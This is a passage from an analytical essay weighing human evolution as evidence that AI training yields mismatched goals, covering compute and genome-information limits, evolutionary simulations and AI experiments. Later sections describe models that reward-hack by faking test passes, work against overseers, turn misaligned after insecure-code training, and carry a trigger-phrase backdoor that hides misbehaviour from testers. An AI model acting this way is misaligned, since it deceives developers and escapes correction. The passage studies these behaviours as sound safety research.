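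The research institute Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Informal estimates for the biggest models of 2026 are around 10^27, but the developers haven't confirmed them. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers the computation from a model's test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose true figure was known. An error of that size hardly matters, because Cotra's anchor is 200 trillion times the figure for Grok 4. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth somehow continued, a single run would match the anchor after about 20 years.

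At Cotra's rate, evolution performed as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training run did. In 2020 she noted that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, was trained with less computation than evolution performed in one second, so by this comparison it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She concluded that developers get much more out of each operation than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom had suggested reasons for this, such as that evolution also selected for immune systems and not just for intelligence, and thought developers might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation.

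So the total is best read as a loose upper bound on the computation needed to produce general intelligence. It is relevant to whether developers have enough computation to produce general abilities, but not to how suddenly those abilities would spread. It has no bearing on goals, because the same 10^41 operations could have produced animals that cared about passing on their genes.

### How much information genes can carry

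A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each holds 2 bits. That makes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, the figure Cotra uses for another of her anchors. Mice have genomes of essentially the same size, so capacity alone doesn't explain why people can do so much more than mice.

Much of the genome also seems to do little. A 2023 comparison of 240 mammals found that selection has kept at least 10.7% of the human genome unusually stable. The ENCODE project reported in 2012 that about 80% of the genome shows some biochemical activity, but many biologists replied that activity does not amount to function. If a tenth of the genome matters, that tenth holds about 75 megabytes, and only some of it concerns the brain.

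Model weights hold far more than the genome. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about a thousand times the capacity of the whole genome. That overstates the difference, because a parameter need not carry 16 useful bits. Researchers estimated in 2025 that language models of a common design can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the weights hold about 180 gigabytes, or about 2,400 times the capacity of the functional part of the genome.

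In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out a similar gap inside the human body. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying the neuron at the far end of one connection takes about 37 bits, since log2(10^11) ≈ 37, so a full wiring list would need about 4 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the genome's total capacity. Genes can therefore supply only rules for growing a brain, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

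In 2024 he and his colleagues imitated the bottleneck in artificial networks. They trained a very small network to generate the weights of a larger one, so that the large one would work as soon as it was built. The large networks often did nearly as well as fully trained ones, although the small network had far fewer parameters than the large one. On the harder problems, networks built this way were also better at learning new tasks. The bottleneck apparently favours simple circuits that can be adapted to many uses.

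This finding is relevant to abilities. If the bottleneck helped make humans versatile, then human versatility is weaker evidence that AI will be versatile, because gradient descent doesn't impose that constraint on a large network. But language models have become quite versatile without the bottleneck, so it can't be the only route to versatility.

The bottleneck matters more for goals. The genome is too small to describe in detail what would help a person's genes in every situation, so it encodes crude signals such as sweetness instead. A language model's weights have ample room for a detailed account of what its developers want. This difference supports critics who think AI training lacks one cause of the human mismatch. But ample room doesn't ensure that training will make the system pursue what its developers want, and no one can calculate the size of a mismatch from a number of gigabytes.

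#### How fast selection can add information

Selection puts information into a genome only through differences in survival and reproduction. If each couple has eight children and two live to breed, selection supplies at most 2 bits per generation (log2 4), and only if every death depends on genes. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated the actual rate at about 0.29 bits per generation, which gives around 10^8 bits over the 500 million generations he allowed since the Cambrian. In 1995 Robert Worden argued that the information that shows up in an animal's traits can grow by at most a small fraction of a bit per generation.

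The human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At Kimura's rate, selection could have added about 70,000 bits since then, or 9 kilobytes. At a tenth of a bit per generation, it could have added 3 kilobytes. At either rate, all the information selection added to the human brain since the split would fit in a short text file.

The physicist David MacKay showed that sex can greatly raise the limit. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the better half of the children survive. The population gains about one good position per generation without sex and on the order of √G with it, because shuffling two parents' genes produces children who vary widely, which gives selection much more variation to act on. For the functional tenth of our genome,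 √G is about 24,000. Over 240,000 generations, that would be enough to set every position many times over, so this limit rules out almost nothing about human evolution. However, the model assumes that the effects of good positions simply add up, which is rarely true of real selection.

In 2022, Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik proved a more general limit that holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination. A population can't gain information faster than its size multiplied by the variation in relative fitness. They count information in the gene frequencies of a whole population, which can exceed what any one animal carries. Some of the disagreement between the older limits probably comes from counting different things.

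If the low estimates are right, general intelligence is only a few kilobytes of change away from an ape's brain. This makes it more plausible that an outer process could find it in a small step, as people who expect sudden jumps in ability suppose. MacKay's limit, unlike Worden's, does not support this claim.

These limits don't apply to gradient descent. Cotra notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even at one useful bit per token, that would be 500 times as much information as the functional part of the genome can hold. Both kinds of limit concern how much information selection could put into the genome, not how closely the resulting motives track fitness.

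### Equations that cover both processes

Defenders of the precedent sometimes appeal to mathematics that treats selection and gradient descent as one kind of process. The usual starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970. If z is some trait, w is an individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks an average over the population, then the average trait changes in one generation by

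Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term measures selection, the tendency of individuals with more of the trait to leave more offspring. The second measures changes in the trait between parent and child. In the moth example, individuals leave three or four offspring depending on which version of a gene they have, and z is 1 for the version that leaves four and 0 for the other. With equal numbers of each, w̄ is 3.5 and the covariance is 0.25. The second term is zero because offspring inherit their parent's version. The share of the four-offspring version rises by 0.25/3.5, or about 0.07, from 1/2 to 4/7.

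Price's equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for anything that can be sorted, including pebbles that waves sort by size. Because it is so general, the fact that it describes two processes is weak evidence that they are alike.

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank used it in 2025 to write natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods in a single form:

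Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever changes, f is the push towards better performance, and ξ is random noise. The term b covers extras such as momentum, which keeps some training methods moving in the direction of earlier steps. M determines how far a given push moves each part of θ. In the simplest gradient descent, M is just the step size. In natural selection, M depends on how much the animals differ in each trait and which traits vary together, so even a strong push has no effect on a trait that all of them share. This expresses in algebra Pope's point about ancestral humans, who all lacked the concept of genetic fitness.

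In 2021, Stephen Whitelam and colleagues studied a method that trains one neural network by adding a small random number to every weight and keeping the change if it does not increase the loss. (Another version sometimes keeps changes that increase it a little.) They proved that as the random numbers shrink, the average path of the weights over many runs becomes the path of gradient descent. In simulations, the match also held for random changes of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

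This works because a random step on a slope is as likely to go up as down, so rejecting the upward steps leaves a slight drift downhill. If each weight changes by about σ, the drift is about 0.4σ per attempt. But in a network with 405 billion weights, each step is about 640,000σ long and almost entirely sideways. The result holds only if the mutations are small enough that the slope stays straight over the whole sideways distance.

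It also leaves out most of biology. The researchers mutated one parent at a time, without sex or a population. They measured a fixed loss directly, whereas an animal's fitness depends on its rivals and surroundings. Above all, they mutated the weights themselves, so the theorem would apply most directly to a hypothetical evolution that edited the connections in adult brains.

Both results support a premise of the inference about goals, that each process responds only to a score, which doesn't favor one setting over another that scores equally in training. How often a mismatch follows depends on which high-scoring setting the process reaches first. That depends on the starting point, the data and the architecture, and the equations don't specify any of these. The results don't bear on the spread of abilities, since an equation for changes in θ has no term for performance on tasks outside training.

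### How many generations selection has had

Modern conditions are very recent on the timescale of natural selection. The table uses a human generation of 27 years. For each change, it starts with a hypothetical favoured gene variant carried by 1% of people, who leave either 1% or 10% more children than everyone else.

| Change | Years ago | Generations | Share now, 1% advantage | Share now, 10% advantage |
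|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive pill | 66 | 2.4 | 1.02% | 1.3% |
| Lasting fall in births across much of Western Europe, from about 1870 | 156 | 5.8 | 1.06% | 1.7% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 440 | 45% | Over 99% |
| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 11,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Selection changes family size faster if thousands of common variants each affect it slightly than if a single rare variant does. Average relative fitness rises each generation by the genetic part of its variance, according to a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. Suppose genes explain a tenth of the variation in family size, as one study of British and Dutch women estimated, and the variance of relative fitness is 0.5. Births per woman would then rise by about 5% a generation if nothing else changed. A population at 1.5 births per woman would need about seven generations, or 190 years, to get back to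 2.1.

These counts are relevant to goals because we can use them to tell which part of the process we are observing. People have had reliable contraception for two or three generations, and selection has hardly begun to respond. We are therefore seeing the human mismatch after conditions changed but before selection has corrected it. This makes the human case more like an AI system that developers release into new conditions and leave alone than one they retrain every few months. The human record doesn't show how large the mismatch would be after a few hundred corrections.

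Comparing the number of generations with the number of training steps is less useful. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, and since most of our ancestors over that period were small and short-lived, there may have been several hundred million generations. GPT-3's training took about 94,000 updates. But a generation adds perhaps a fraction of a bit of information to the genome, while each of those updates used 3.2 million tokens to adjust 175 billion parameters. The count alone isn't evidence about abilities or goals. Pope's estimate of how fast culture accumulates learning has the same weakness.

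### What could predict the size of a mismatch

The most promising quantity is the speed of correction compared with the speed of change. Population geneticists have a formula for this, which Michael Lynch and Russell Lande developed in the 1990s for species in a changing climate. Suppose the best value of a trait moves by k each generation, and selection closes a fraction r of whatever gap exists. The gap stops growing when the two balance:

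gap = k / r

If conditions shift by one unit each generation and selection closes 5% of the gap each generation, the population ends up trailing by 20 units. If selection closed 80%, it would trail by 1.25 units. A real species may die out before the gap settles. We could read this as a rough model of AI development, where k is the mismatch that each new use or ability adds and r is the share of the total mismatch that a round of retraining removes.

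Nobody seems to have measured k or r for human goals, which would need a unit for the distance between wanting ice cream and wanting descendants. The formula also assumes that the outer process can respond to the gap. In the maze with red doors, no training case separates "go to doors" from "go to red things", so r is zero and the mismatch can grow for as long as conditions keep changing. Selection also can't act on very small differences. In a population with about 10,000 effective breeders, as geneticists often assume for early humans, chance outweighs any difference in fitness smaller than about 1 in 20,000. Motives with such similar effects on reproduction would have survived or vanished by luck. A developer can estimate the corresponding quantity for an AI system by counting how often the training data rewards the intended goal and penalizes a particular rival, but nobody can make that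 count for human evolution.

The closest thing to a working formula comes from experiments on language models. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published it in 2022. They used one large reward model (a network that scores answers) as a stand-in for what people really want. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its judgements, optimized a language model against one of these imitations, and recorded the score from the original. When they optimized by generating many answers and picking the best, the original score followed

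R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is a measure of how far the optimized system has moved from where it started. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, which are made-up values, the real score rises until d is 5, then falls, and is back to where it began when d is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger imitations tended to do better, and α and β changed smoothly with their size, so the researchers could predict some results before getting them.

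The formula predicts how much real performance developers lose by optimizing an imperfect measure of it. It doesn't predict the system's goals or its behavior in conditions unlike its training. To use it, researchers must also estimate α and β by fitting a curve to many measurements of the same kind of system at different levels of optimization. Human evolution provides only one such measurement, and there is no agreed scale for it.

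## Testing the comparison on AI systems

Researchers can simulate an outer process and an inner one thousands of times, which gives them the repeated measurements that human history lacks. They can also train language models and watch how the models behave in new conditions. Both kinds of experiment help show whether the human pattern depends on something that AI training shares.

### Evolution in miniature

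Miller explains how selection shapes reward circuits using a simulation from Ackley and Littman (1991). Its creatures inherit a fixed scoring network and learn during their lives. The study compared them with creatures that could only learn, only evolve, or do neither. More populations survived to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Ackley and Littman then ran one successful population far beyond the usual time limit, and it eventually died out.

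They also described an effect called shielding. Selection removes a bad scoring network only if it leads to bad behaviour, so if creatures are born behaving well, errors in the scoring network do little harm and can build up over the generations. Similarly, if an AI system already behaves well throughout its training, its developers get no signal for correcting its goals.

The original report gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world as a 100 by 100 grid with plants, predators, walls and trees to hide in. They ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

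| What the creatures could do | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learn and evolve | 1,075 |
| Learn only | 1,015 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 |
| Neither (random movement) | 864 |
| Evolve only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together again did best, but evolution added only about 6% to what learning achieved on its own, and evolution without learning did worse than wandering at random. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of rules, creatures that learned and evolved lasted 1,277 steps. The design of the learner therefore mattered more than whether selection acted on it. However, 2,000 steps may be too few for selection to have much effect. The journalist Kevin Kelly reports in his 1994 book *Out of Control* that successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps.

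#### Agents that stopped having children

*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) reports a result closer to the human mismatch. Its agents lived among 8,000 edible and 10,000 poisonous plants and decided when to mate. Each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. Agents learned from gains and losses of energy, but children did not inherit what their parents had learned.

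With selection alone, the population lasted about 1,000 steps. With learning, it lasted much longer, but it had almost disappeared after 15,000 steps. Mating used more energy than most other actions, so agents learned to avoid it. They mated about once every 3,000 steps, while the average agent was only 1,000 steps old. The researchers then replaced the energy-based reward for mating with a fixed one. Even a reward of zero was enough to save the population, because nearly every other action except eating had a negative reward.

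In this case, an inner process did what its reward encouraged and nearly destroyed the population that selection acted on. The agents did not have to become intelligent or move to a new environment first. But the researchers had chosen the faulty reward themselves, and changing one number fixed the problem. The experiment shows how much damage a badly chosen reward can do, and is weaker evidence of how often an outer process would choose one.

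Learning also weakened selection, the outer process, by keeping alive agents that it would otherwise have removed. Many surviving agents saved energy by doing nothing and never learned which plants were safe. In a second world with milder poison, where selection alone could sustain a population, agents that could also learn took longer to find the right food and had fewer children.

#### Why the best reward is not the score

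The next question is whether an outer process would choose a mismatched reward even if it searched almost perfectly. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a way to study this, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), developed it further. They kept an agent's reward, which it learns from, separate from its fitness, which the outer process measures. The best reward function is

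r* = argmax E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. Fitness itself is one of the possible rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly. It can do better.

In their first experiment, an agent lives in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats in the step immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, averaging fitness over 200 environments. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function there rewarded eating but also made opening boxes attractive, so agents practised on empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions made agents open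 boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

In the second experiment, a worm sat at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, where the agent couldn't see it without going there. The agent also mistakenly acted as if worms would reappear where it had found them.

| What the agent's reward favoured | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
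|---|---|
| Eating worms (the same as fitness) | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly actions it had not taken recently, and slightly eating | 408.7 |

The best reward gave a weight of 0.989 to unfamiliar actions and 0.147 to eating. A creature that mainly seeks novelty therefore does best when the outer process counts only worms.

This is better evidence for the frequency claim than the human case, because it comes with a reason we can apply to other cases. Singh and colleagues explain that a reward other than fitness helps when an agent has a short life or a poor understanding of its world. With enough time and a good enough learning method, an agent rewarded directly for fitness would also find the best behaviour. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do strictly better if it simply wanted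 as many descendants as possible.

Language models understand a lot about what their developers want, so developers have less reason to reward them for something else. But training might still produce a substitute goal that scores equally well. The researchers also never moved the novelty-seeking agent to a world in which novelty was useless or dangerous, which is the step that matters most in the argument about AI.

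#### Newer simulations

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a world with no central evaluation of fitness. Agents inherit a reward function, learn from it, and reproduce or die depending on their age and energy. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), agents' reward functions changed during continuous learning, and the population gave up a behaviour that was initially rewarding but proved harmful, without researchers intervening. This supports the idea that such a mismatch can shrink if correction continues after conditions change.

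Another project rewards agents directly for what natural selection favours, which never happened in nature. Under one of the rewards proposed in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), an agent earns extra reward for each living relative, equal to their genetic similarity. Two relatives with similarities of 0.5 and 0.25 would earn it 0.75 points. An experimenter could train agents this way and then check whether they still favour relatives in an environment where doing so no longer earns points.

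*Habitats* (2026) more closely copies the separation between genes and learning. Its reward functions are short programs that evolve over generations. Each new program trains a new agent from scratch, so nothing an earlier agent learned passes directly into the new one's network. Successful pairs of programs and agents carry over to the next generation, but the agents no longer learn.

Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind worked with much stronger learners in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). They used an outer process to adjust the rule by which a population of agents learned to play video games. The resulting rule beat existing ones on the Atari games used to find it and also did well on games it had not been used on. This supports the first premise of the inference about abilities, that an outer process can find a way of learning that works well beyond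 its original tasks. The games' scores defined success throughout, so the result is not evidence about goals.

### What a decisive test would vary

None of these experiments measured both abilities and goals while varying the features that people disagree about. A decisive test would start with an outer process that shapes a learner and change at least three things.

The first is the number of learning steps the inner process takes for each step of the outer one. Pope's explanation of the human jump depends on this ratio being enormous, about a billion to one. An experimenter could vary the ratio by dividing the same total amount of learning into many short lives or a few long ones.

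The second is how much the outer process can pass on. Singh and colleagues passed on only a reward function, which in the worm experiment was two numbers. Ackley and Littman passed on the scoring network and the starting weights for behaviour. Ordinary AI training keeps everything the network has learned so far. Ackley and Littman tried something similar in another experiment, with about a million individuals, which Kelly describes in *Out of Control*. Solutions were almost twice as good when parents passed on the code they had improved during life as when they passed on the code they were born with. The amount passed on affects abilities, but Kelly's account doesn't cover its effect on goals.

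The third is how far conditions shift after training. In the maze with red doors, a simple measure is the share of situations in which "go to doors" and "go to red things" lead to different places. The share is zero in training, and the experimenter could raise it gradually to one.

A fourth variable worth testing is whether the training data describes the intended goal, because Pope thinks humans never came to value genetic fitness for lack of such a description.

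The test should measure skill and aim separately. In the maze, skill is how often the agent reaches whatever it heads for, and aim is how often it heads for the door. Suppose both are 95% in training. If skill is 90% and aim is 30% in the new mazes, the agent has kept its ability but lost its goal, as the sharp left turn predicts. If both fall to 30%, it has stopped working well. The experimenter should also check that the agent can reach a blue door when there is nothing else in the maze, since otherwise a low score for aim might only mean that it doesn't recognize blue doors.

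Both sides should commit to predictions before seeing the results. These follow fairly naturally from their arguments, though neither side has agreed to them.

| Condition | Prediction if the human pattern is general | Prediction if its causes were peculiar to evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Many inner steps, little passed on | Abilities jump and goals depart from the score | The same |
| Everything learned is passed on | Goals still depart, because training scores only behaviour | Abilities rise smoothly and goals stay close to what earned reward |
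| Conditions shift further | Skill holds up while aim falls | Skill and aim hold up or fall together |
| The learner becomes more capable | The gap between skill and aim widens | The gap stays the same or narrows |

The first row can't settle anything, because both sides expect the same result, but it would be a useful check that the simulation can reproduce the human pattern. The second row matters much more. If one side gives a mismatch there a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, one clear result favours one side by 4 to 1, and three independent results in the same direction favour it by 64 to 1. Humanity is a single observed case, so it cannot provide this kind of repeated evidence. Three runs of the same kind of network in similar mazes would not be independent, though.

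An experimenter can also bias this test unintentionally. She will nearly always get a mismatch if she always includes a rival goal that is easier to learn than the intended one, and never if she leaves such goals out. Generating the mazes at random and counting how often an easier rival goal appears would help reduce this bias.

Defenders of the precedent could also reject a reassuring result from small agents by saying that the problem begins only with general intelligence. Testing agents of several sizes would partly answer this objection, as long as both sides stated in advance what trend they expected.

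### How trained networks have generalized

Researchers have also studied generalization directly in AI systems, and one early experiment resembles the red-door maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran skilfully past it to the end. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains, the researchers had specified the goal correctly, since the agent earned its reward only by collecting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this example to explain goal misgeneralization. The experiment establishes the possibility claim for gradient descent without relying on evolution. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced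 the problem, which shows that it is sensitive to the training data.

#### Insecure code

Language models provide much richer evidence, and some of it was unexpected. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about the model's values or its attitude to people. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

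On eight questions the researchers had selected, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave users dangerous advice. On a broader set of questions they had fixed in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

In the control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explained that it was for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone did not cause the change, which depended on what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote it. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so someone who tested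 it without the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

The human precedent doesn't predict this pattern very well. A taste for sugar can become harmful when the food supply changes, but it doesn't make people cruel. In this experiment, narrow training changed the model's behaviour far outside the subject it was trained on. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text what kinds of characters do such things, and the examples pushed it towards one of them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, supports this explanation. It reports that a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic character largely controlled the effect, and that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to return a misaligned model to normal.

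Optimists and pessimists can both cite these results. A small amount of bad training made the model behave badly in many contexts, but a much smaller amount of good training restored its behavior. Researchers surveyed before publication had not expected the original result, so neither side can count it as a successful prediction.

#### Cheating on coding tasks

Betley and colleagues chose their training examples to be harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines whether something similar could happen during the ordinary training that companies use. It studies reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a model can end a program in a way that makes the tests appear to have passed.

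The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through additional training documents or through its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores for misaligned behaviour rose on every test, although they had never trained it to misbehave in those other ways. It described harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals, and sometimes worked against the people checking its behaviour.

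Standard safety training based on conversations fixed the model's behaviour in conversations but not in all of the longer tasks where it acted on its own. This result resembles the evolutionary precedent more than any other in the study, because the outer process corrected behaviour in the conditions where it applied, while the mismatch remained in others.

The researchers also found three remedies: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The last remedy reduced misaligned behaviour on other tests by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks. The behaviour and the reward were nearly the same with and without the instruction, so neither alone determined how the model generalized. Developers can tell a model in one sentence what a reward means, whereas animals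 shaped by natural selection get no such explanation.

The study shows that misalignment can arise from realistic training, which makes it a more relevant existence proof than humans' use of contraception. It doesn't show how often misalignment arises in practice, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks that it could exploit. They did not find the same broad misalignment in Anthropic's released models.

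#### When intended behaviour spread

If bad behaviour can spread from narrow training, good behaviour might spread as well. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this during pretraining, when a model first learns from a large collection of text. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied how much of the text discussed AI systems behaving well or badly. Models misbehaved more often in test scenarios when the text included more documents about badly behaved AI, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

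This is good evidence that developers can influence a model's goals through the text it is given, which a genome could not do for human ancestors. It doesn't show that the intended behaviour would survive a large change in conditions. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and a model's answers to test scenarios may differ from its behaviour during a long task.

Another 2026 result concerns how AI systems fail when they do fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues asked whether a model's mistakes come from consistently pursuing the wrong thing or from behaving inconsistently. They ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split the error into two parts:

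error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. In the experiments, the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more inconsistent than smaller ones in several experiments, but not in all of them.

Humans who use contraception consistently pursue other goals, and if the inference about goals is right, AI systems will do the same. These results suggest that many AI failures are not consistent in this way. But the results measure what share of a system's error is inconsistent, not its total error, so a very capable system could make few mistakes and still have a consistent wrong goal behind some of them.

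### Casualty counts and the averages of past wars

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, published in January 2026, gives the availability of evidence like this as its first reason for abandoning the evolutionary comparison. The essay compares two arguments about war. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to expect fewer than a million in the next war, though we might adjust for modern weapons or for a particular conflict that seems likely. It would be absurd to conclude from the same fact that the Russo-Ukrainian war has had fewer than a million casualties, because even uncertain reports from that war are much better evidence than the average of all wars.

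Suppose 95% of past wars had fewer than a million casualties. Before we look at any reports from a particular war, the odds are 19 to 1 against its total exceeding a million. If the reports are 100 times as probable when the total exceeds a million as when it doesn't, the odds become 100 to 19 in favor, and we should be about 84% confident that the total is over a million.

On this view, a broad comparison with evolution might have been a reasonable part of someone's best guess in 2005, when there was little other evidence. Now researchers can train systems with a particular method and test how they behave in new conditions. The evidence from these tests may be poor, but it is still much better than an analogy.

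The essay also gives an example of an analogy that failed. Its author would have guessed in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have easily observed goals, because the two go together in animals. But chatbots later held intelligent conversations with little sign of pursuing any goal. This is a fair criticism of reasoning from animals, although developers have since trained systems to carry out long tasks, and these are more goal-directed than the early chatbots.

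Some readers thought the essay attacked the wrong target. One commenter pointed out that the underlying argument can be made without mentioning evolution. The argument is that we can't tell from a low loss how a system achieves it, so we can't infer much about its behaviour in new conditions without studying it. Evolution and the coin experiment are both evidence for this. Put this way, the argument supports the essay's recommendation to examine the systems themselves, but it gives no reason to assume that they will generalize well.

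### Whether present systems represent later ones

The comparison with casualty counts assumes that our evidence comes from the thing we want to know about. But Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about systems far more capable than any that exist. Testing present systems to learn about those is more like using reports from the latest war to predict the next one. The essay allows the use of broad averages for that kind of forecast, so its example doesn't make the evolutionary precedent worthless.

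More capable systems could behave differently. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes alignment as the gap between a true objective and the proxy, or stand-in, that developers use for training. Imitating human drivers, for example, is a natural proxy for driving well, but a better imitator could copy the drivers' mistakes more accurately. More capable models can exploit subtler gaps, so a proxy that works for a weak system may fail for a strong one. In the January 2026 *Nature* version of their work, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers about 20% of the time for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The success of safety methods now therefore doesn't show that they will keep working.

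But this objection also applies to the human precedent, because humans are not superintelligent either. Humans also differ from future AI systems in how the outer process changed them, what they learned from and whether anyone could retrain them. Present AI systems differ from future ones mainly in ability, and perhaps in some details of training. Someone who thinks a large difference in ability makes the evidence from GPT-4o useless should not rely on evidence from human evolution.

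Defenders could reply that in humans the mismatch appeared late, as Yudkowsky emphasizes, which may not be true of present AI systems. An observer testing early humans on the savannah would have found little wrong, so the precedent is a real example of a mismatch that stayed hidden until abilities grew.

However, the human record doesn't show that greater ability was the cause. Sea turtles crawl towards street lamps because their surroundings changed, not because they became more intelligent. Human ability mattered at least partly because it changed human surroundings so quickly. If a shift in conditions breaks the connection, researchers can study this in present systems by exposing them to larger shifts. If ability itself breaks it, they can compare models of different sizes, as Betley and colleagues did with two generations of GPT. A trend across models could still change abruptly at a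 higher level of ability, but one species provides no trend and can't show where the change would come.

We can use the same kind of rough calculation to compare the human case with tests on AI systems. The human case, with a 0.3 chance that AI training shares evolution's rate of mismatch, raised the estimated probability of a mismatch in AI from 0.5 to 0.55. If researchers ran 20 independent tests on present systems and found a mismatch in four, the rule of succession would give an estimate of 5/22, or about 0.23, for systems like those.

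If there is a 50% chance that far more capable systems share this rate, and our estimate stays at 0.5 if they don't, the combined estimate is about 0.36. The tests lower the estimate by 14 percentage points, while the human case raised it by five. The human case would have the larger effect only if the chance that far more capable systems share the rate were below about 18%.

Twenty tests of language models are unlikely to be independent, since developers train these models on much the same text with similar methods. If the correlation between tests is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 1.9 independent tests. The estimate from the tests then rises to about 0.35, and the human case has the greater effect if the chance that present systems represent later ones is below about 34%. These figures are made up, and different tests could just as easily find frequent mismatches and add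 to the case for worry. But anyone who gives present systems so little weight that the human case matters more needs to explain why the 0.3 for humans shouldn't fall as well.
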